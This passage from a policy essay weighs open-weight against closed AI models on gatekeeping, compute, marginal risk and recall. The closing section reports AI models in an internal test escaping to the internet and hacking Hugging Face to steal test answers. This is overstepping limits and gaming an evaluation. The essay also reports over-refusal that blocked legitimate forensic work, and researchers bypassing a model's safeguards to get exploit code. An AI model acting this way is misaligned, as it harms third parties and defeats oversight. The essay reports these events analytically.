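The freeware comparison goes too far in one respect. Few people could change a compiled program as thoroughly and cheaply as the Qwen developers changed their model. Outsiders also learn more from weights than Nobel and colleagues suggest. Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that releasing a model's weights necessarily reveals its structure. He wrote that leading Chinese developers had already used Llama's structure and training process to train models of their own that performed about as well. But those developers needed their own data and computing power, so a hobbyist with the weights couldn't have done the same.

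The comparison with open-source software is weakest on how improvements spread. Intel and AMD regularly contribute code to Linux that helps it run well on their chips, and every user benefits. Nobel and colleagues argue that open weights allow nothing equivalent, because an outsider can't predict how a change would affect the rest of the model. People who retrain a model get their own separate version, and they have to start again when the developer releases a new model.

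When more people can read a program's code, they are more likely to find and repair its security flaws. Withers notes that people can't read a neural network in this way, and that even a well-understood weakness in one is usually hard to fix. In a mild example from Nobel and colleagues, some models overuse the word "delve", possibly because their training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but outsiders can only guess without the data. Outside researchers can still test an open model for bad behavior, and they can study its inner workings, which a closed model doesn't allow, but they can't repair the shared original.

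Open weights look even less like a protocol, which is a set of rules that lets different machines communicate. The internet's protocols became more valuable as more people adopted them, because each new user was someone else to reach. But two people can email each other or share a document while using different AI models, and neither gains much if the other switches to the same one. A popular open model does attract tools and tutorials, but so do popular closed products.

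Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who has written about open source since the 1990s, thinks the debate about weights largely misses what made the internet open. He compares releasing weights to Intel publishing its chip designs in the PC era, which he says would have been useful to some people but wouldn't have produced Linux or the Web. He says people contribute to a system when they can understand one piece of it, change that piece and share the result without reworking everything else.

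Two examples in O'Reilly's 2026 essay on open-source AI suggest that a program's design can affect collaboration independently of its license. AT&T owned Unix and licensed it commercially, yet programmers improved it together because it consisted of small tools that worked with one another. OpenOffice was open source, but it was one large, tangled program and never attracted much of a community.

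For AI, he puts more hope in standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which lets any AI application connect to any tool or data source that supports it. Anthropic, which sells closed models, created the protocol, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now oversees it. A customer whose tools all use the protocol can fairly easily switch from one company's model to another's. The protocol's role is much closer to that of the internet's protocols, and it works with both closed and open models.

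But being able to switch only helps if there is an acceptable alternative. If every good model were closed and their developers all refused the same customer, a shared protocol wouldn't help. O'Reilly also calls open weights "necessary but not sufficient". His 2026 essay reports a developer's complaint that the leading closed models increasingly fix a product's behavior in the weights, where customers can't change it.

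### Computing power as a permission point

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides AI into eight components, including computing power, data and labor, each of which can be more or less open. Different companies control different components, so people who use a free model can still depend on the companies that control the other components.

Open weights depend most obviously on hardware. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, describe weights as "inert" until someone supplies the computers and engineering to run them. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes one byte, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, and a home computer with 64 gigabytes could hold about 2% of it. Krikorian points out that many smaller open models run on a laptop, but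 most people have to pay a company to run the largest ones.

A company that hosts an open model is usually a weaker gatekeeper than the developer of a closed one. Any company with enough hardware can offer the same open model, so a customer whom one host refuses can try another. A chip shortage would make switching harder, but the customer still wouldn't be tied to a single seller.

Few organizations can afford to train a leading model. In 2023 Howard estimated the cost at around $100 million, and Withers expected it to pass $1 billion within a few years. Howard thought that volunteers could train large models by pooling their gaming computers over the internet, which would also make limits on computing power impossible to enforce. Two years later, according to Tan and colleagues, well-funded private companies had trained all of the strongest and most widely used open models. One of Meta's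 Llama models had about 6 million downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared with 29,000 for OLMo, a similar-sized model from the nonprofit and academic side of the field.

Governments can also control who gets the hardware. Withers wrote in 2024 that US export controls on chips were limiting China's ability to train models that need a lot of computing power, but warned that open weights get around these controls because Chinese developers can download models they might not be able to train themselves. Somebody with enough chips still has to train those models first.

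Open-weight AI depends more on continued funding than the internet's protocols did, because models go out of date quickly. Engineers can use a good protocol for decades, but people who rely on open weights need somebody to keep paying for new ones. A developer can't take back weights that are already public, but it can decline to publish the next set. The French company Mistral did this in 2024, when it withheld the weights of Mistral Large after releasing those of its earlier flagship models.

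### Use, revenue and lag

Krikorian's figures for open models, about a third of the world's AI work and 4% of the revenue, come from Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report. He doesn't explain how Mozilla measured "work", and Mozilla has an interest in open models doing well. If the two figures cover the same market, closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work.

Competition probably explains part of the difference. Several companies can host the same open model, which pushes its price toward the cost of running it. This benefits customers and anyone building a product on the model, but the developer earns little from the model to pay for training the next one. The supply of open models therefore depends on investors, governments and companies that make their money elsewhere.

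In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models take about three months on average to match the best closed models, a figure that Nobel and colleagues cite. Withers had predicted in 2024 that this lag might grow because of rising costs, secrecy about training methods and a shortage of good data. So far that doesn't seem to have happened. Krikorian wrote in July 2026 that the difference in performance between open and closed models had narrowed sharply over the previous year, though unevenly across tasks.

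An average lag of three months considerably weakens the fear of gatekeepers. A startup that a closed developer turns away can usually get an open-weight model that is nearly as good, or wait a little for one that is as good. But the estimate is more than a year old, and the lag for any particular ability may be far from the average. The lag also stays short only while companies with enough computing power keep releasing their weights.

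### The internet's own gatekeepers

Dominant companies emerged on the open internet, and Beck and Moore (2024) argue in *How We Lost the Internet* that its design was partly responsible. The basic network carries packets from one point to another without storing them for later. That suits a conversation better than a popular video, which millions of people want to watch at different times. If a central server sends a separate copy to each of a million viewers, and each copy crosses 12 links, the network carries 12 million transmissions for every packet of the video. Storing copies two links from each viewer reduces that to about 2 million.

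The public network didn't offer this kind of storage, so private companies built it. By Beck and Moore's rough figures, one of the largest content delivery networks grew from 200,000 servers in 2017 to 350,000 in 2022. Beck and Moore hypothesize that the expense of such systems favored very large companies and businesses based on targeted advertising, though they accept that mergers and monopoly power also mattered.

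If they are right, a function left out of the shared layer sometimes goes to whoever can afford to provide it on a huge scale. Open weights leave out a good deal, including the computers to run the model, the memory of past conversations and the connections to other software. Tan and colleagues, like Krikorian, expect control to concentrate in these areas.

Supporters can reply that openness still let new companies in. O'Reilly credits open-source software with allowing Google and Amazon to grow outside Microsoft's control, while Beck and Moore name the same two companies among the giants that now dominate the internet. Both accounts can be true. O'Reilly also says that in every wave of computing, the eventual winner has gradually closed its products to protect its position.

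Open weights could give a similar opening to new companies that build AI products on existing models, since they can start with free weights and rent the hardware. A company that wants to train its own leading model still has to obtain the chips and funding.

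## Whether harms can be dealt with after a model's release

Permissionless innovation leaves most problems to be dealt with after they appear, so it depends on someone being able to deal with them then. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, mostly trusts people to adapt by trial and error. Where that isn't enough, he prefers education, social pressure, self-regulation and the enforcement of existing law, especially the common law, which lets people sue those who harm them.

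Dealing with harms after release works well when the early harms are small enough to learn from, people can find out who caused them, and the damage can still be repaired. FidoNet's wrong-number calls are a good example, because they were annoying but not dangerous, and none of the operators wanted them to continue. People who misuse an AI model on purpose, however, do not want to stop.

### Thierer's exceptions

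Thierer added a section to the second edition of his book on when precaution does make sense, the question he had heard most often about the first edition. He would apply at least a light version of the precautionary principle to threats of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm". According to a table in the book, the harm should also be highly probable. His examples are uranium and bazookas, which governments already restrict. He calls this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle". He still wants officials to weigh the costs and benefits first, since a restriction can create dangers of its own.

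Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, applied the exceptions to AI. He accepted that "killer robots" and pervasive automated policing with facial recognition might require some precautionary regulation, but he rejected precaution as the default for AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that humanity can't handle threats to its own survival by trial and error. Thierer replied that this doesn't mean the precautionary principle should prevail, partly because the controls might not work. Software has no physical form and is harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which are expensive and need rare materials.

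That is a reason to doubt that a government could stop AI research, but it also weakens the case for releasing weights. If nobody can contain software once it has spread, the best time to prevent harm is before the developer publishes the weights.

Whether advanced models fall under Thierer's exceptions depends on how many of the criteria a harm must meet. The book reads as though a harm must meet all of them. Thierer gave a similar list in a post sharing a draft book chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, but joined the items with "or".

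Neither hacking nor biological weapons meets all five criteria. People are already using AI to hack, so the harm is probable and immediate, but most victims recover. A biological weapon could kill a great many people, and nobody could undo that, but experts disagree about how likely an AI model is to enable an attack that wouldn't otherwise happen. So if a harm must meet all five criteria, today's open models probably fall outside the exception. If two or three of the serious criteria are enough, some of these models may fall inside it.

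The requirement of high probability is the hardest to defend. A 2% chance of a catastrophe isn't "highly probable", but few people would accept it in return for cheaper software.

### What a release changes

According to the NTIA, once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can adapt the model to purposes the developer never intended, which includes training away its safeguards and passing on the altered copy. The developer can no longer see what users are doing, cut them off or take the weights back. People can also run the model on their own computers without sharing their data with the developer, which protects a hospital's patient records, for example, but also hides misuse.

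A website can remove a model's weights, but people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them. Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

The contrast with closed models is only partial. The NTIA noted that users can also get around a closed model's safeguards by phrasing requests cleverly or by retraining the model through the developer's own service. And legal demands may still have some effect on the use of the largest open models, because people usually run them in commercial data centers, which governments can locate.

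In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) made an early case for caution, arguing that developers might soon train models too dangerous to open-source. They wanted developers to consider other ways of getting the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers access to a model without publishing it. The NTIA describes a related option, staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and can stop if problems appear.

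Thierer's criterion concerns whether the harm is irreversible, not whether the release is. If someone uses an open model to write phishing emails, no one can recall the weights, but a bank can still refund its customers and a mail provider can still improve its filter. Being unable to recall a model matters most when the other remedies are weak.

Release also makes it harder to trace misuse and hold people liable for it. The developer of a closed model has logs of what each account asked for. If a stranger runs an altered copy on a private computer, investigators have to work backward from the damage. Courts can punish the people they identify, but that deters only those who expect to be caught. Even Thierer, who wanted officials to pursue bad actors, acknowledged in his 2024 comment to the NTIA that it will be hard to constrain what people do with open models after release.

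### Marginal risk

Supporters of open weights reply that these dangers should be compared with those of existing alternatives. Thierer pointed out in the same comment that instructions for making weapons were in books and online videos long before anyone released a language model. The NTIA likewise focused on marginal risk, to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives that are about as dangerous.

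*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst specifies a threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and what defenses exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and asks how easily people could defend against the added risk. The analyst should also state the assumptions behind the answer.

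Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for, as one example, software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this before language models existed, and defenders used the same kind of tools on their own software and could use AI as well. But the researchers found a considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, where victims have few good defenses. For many other misuses, they thought the existing research was too incomplete to determine the marginal risk.

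The procedure still seems right to methodical critics on both sides, but the 2024 answer on hacking is out of date. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

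The risk an open model adds should be measured against the models attackers can already use. Most attackers can't use Mythos 5. They can use Fable 5, which blocks many requests, or weaker models. So although an open model as good as Mythos 5 would add little to what Mythos 5 can do, it would give most attackers much more capability than they have now.

Keeping a model closed might not keep its hacking abilities from attackers for long. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that also holds for hacking, keeping a model closed gives defenders a few months, which is useful if they find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The delay helps less with equipment that nobody updates.

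Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also miss accumulated risk, because each open model becomes part of the existing technology against which analysts judge the next. Ten releases could each add a little risk and pass the test, even though most people would have rejected the tenth if it had come first. Comparing each new model with the technology available at a fixed date, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal the accumulated risk.

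### The internet's security record

Engineers have spent decades fixing the internet's security problems after they appear. In *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*, Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) argue that the end-to-end principle left the network with no built-in "immune system". A network that keeps its functions simple will carry malicious software as readily as anything else, and the computers at the end points can't be upgraded fast enough to protect them. Attackers have exploited a single flaw across large numbers of machines within minutes. Infected computers can then sit unnoticed for years in a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under an attacker's control.

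Madhavapeddy and colleagues also blame the reliance of most computers on a few operating systems, which means that one flaw can expose millions of machines. They suggest, though they admit the view may be controversial, that the success of open-source software contributed to this uniformity by encouraging programmers to reuse the same code. One flaw could similarly affect thousands of companies if they all built products on the same open model, although relying on a few closed models would carry the same risk.

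Madhavapeddy and colleagues' remedy is to "re-decentralise" the internet and make its software more varied, rather than to install a gatekeeper. In one thought experiment, computers on a local network scan their neighbors for infections, then isolate or repair the infected machines without waiting for the owners. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, because a computer can't easily distinguish a light bulb from a pacemaker before disconnecting it.

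Thierer is more optimistic about openness and security. He told the NTIA that open systems "help us find vulnerabilities and quickly address them", and that regulation could interrupt this process. His comment offers little evidence for the claim. The claim is plausible for open-source software but less so for weights, given Withers's point that neural networks are difficult to repair. An open model can still help defenders in a different way, by finding flaws in other software.

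Overall, the internet's record gives some support to dealing with harms afterward. People have cleaned infected machines, restored files and replaced stolen passwords, and the internet has remained useful enough that almost nobody wants to give it up. But those harms are mostly recoverable, so we can't infer from them how well the same approach would handle an irreversible one. The repairs also relied on people wanting them, as a company with vulnerable computers wants a security update. A criminal with an altered AI model has no reason to install a safer version.

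### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released the two models, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

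According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic defended its closed model with a marginal-risk argument. It reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The company has since proposed a scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards, with one criterion being how far a method takes the user beyond existing tools.

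Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more harmless requests. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he had withdrawn the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1.

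The episode supports both sides of the argument. Chilson and Whitehair had worried in 2024 about what a gatekeeper could do. Here, customers around the world lost a product overnight because of a single letter to Anthropic, and they had no say. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A business running an open model on its own computers would have been much harder to cut off.

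But the recall worked. Anthropic removed the models, changed a safety filter and put them back, and every customer got the new version. If the company had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, the order would have come three days too late, and anyone with a copy could have ignored the change. If Anthropic's tests are right, the recall prevented little harm in this case. A recall would matter more if somebody discovered a dangerous ability after release.

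### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI system broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company wanted to use AI to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models from commercial providers. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them.

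Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the passwords and keys mentioned in it left Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

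The refusals were a predictable drawback of the safeguards. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, and the filter it added after the June recall blocked more of them. Neither company has said that the new filter caused the trouble at Hugging Face. Still, a recall that makes a model safer for the public can also make it less useful to defenders.

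This is the best evidence so far for the July open letter's claim that defenders need capable open models, but it is a single incident at a company with its own hardware and AI specialists. The blogger peteridah cautions in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that it doesn't establish that open models are generally safer. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised having a suitable model vetted and ready before an attack.

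OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had caused the intrusion by accident. Its own models, including one it had not released, had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability. To see how much the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and left off the filters it uses for customers. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

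Private weights didn't prevent this attack, in which the developer itself had turned down the safeguards, but they did help afterward. OpenAI could identify its models as the source, which Hugging Face had been unable to do, and it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model. If a stranger had used an open model, there might have been no company with records to examine and no single copy to shut down.

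OpenAI also added Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders access to its models' security abilities. Programs like this could solve much of the problem of refusals without anyone publishing weights, if defenders are approved before an attack begins. Hugging Face's intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, when a defender who still had to apply might not have been approved in time.
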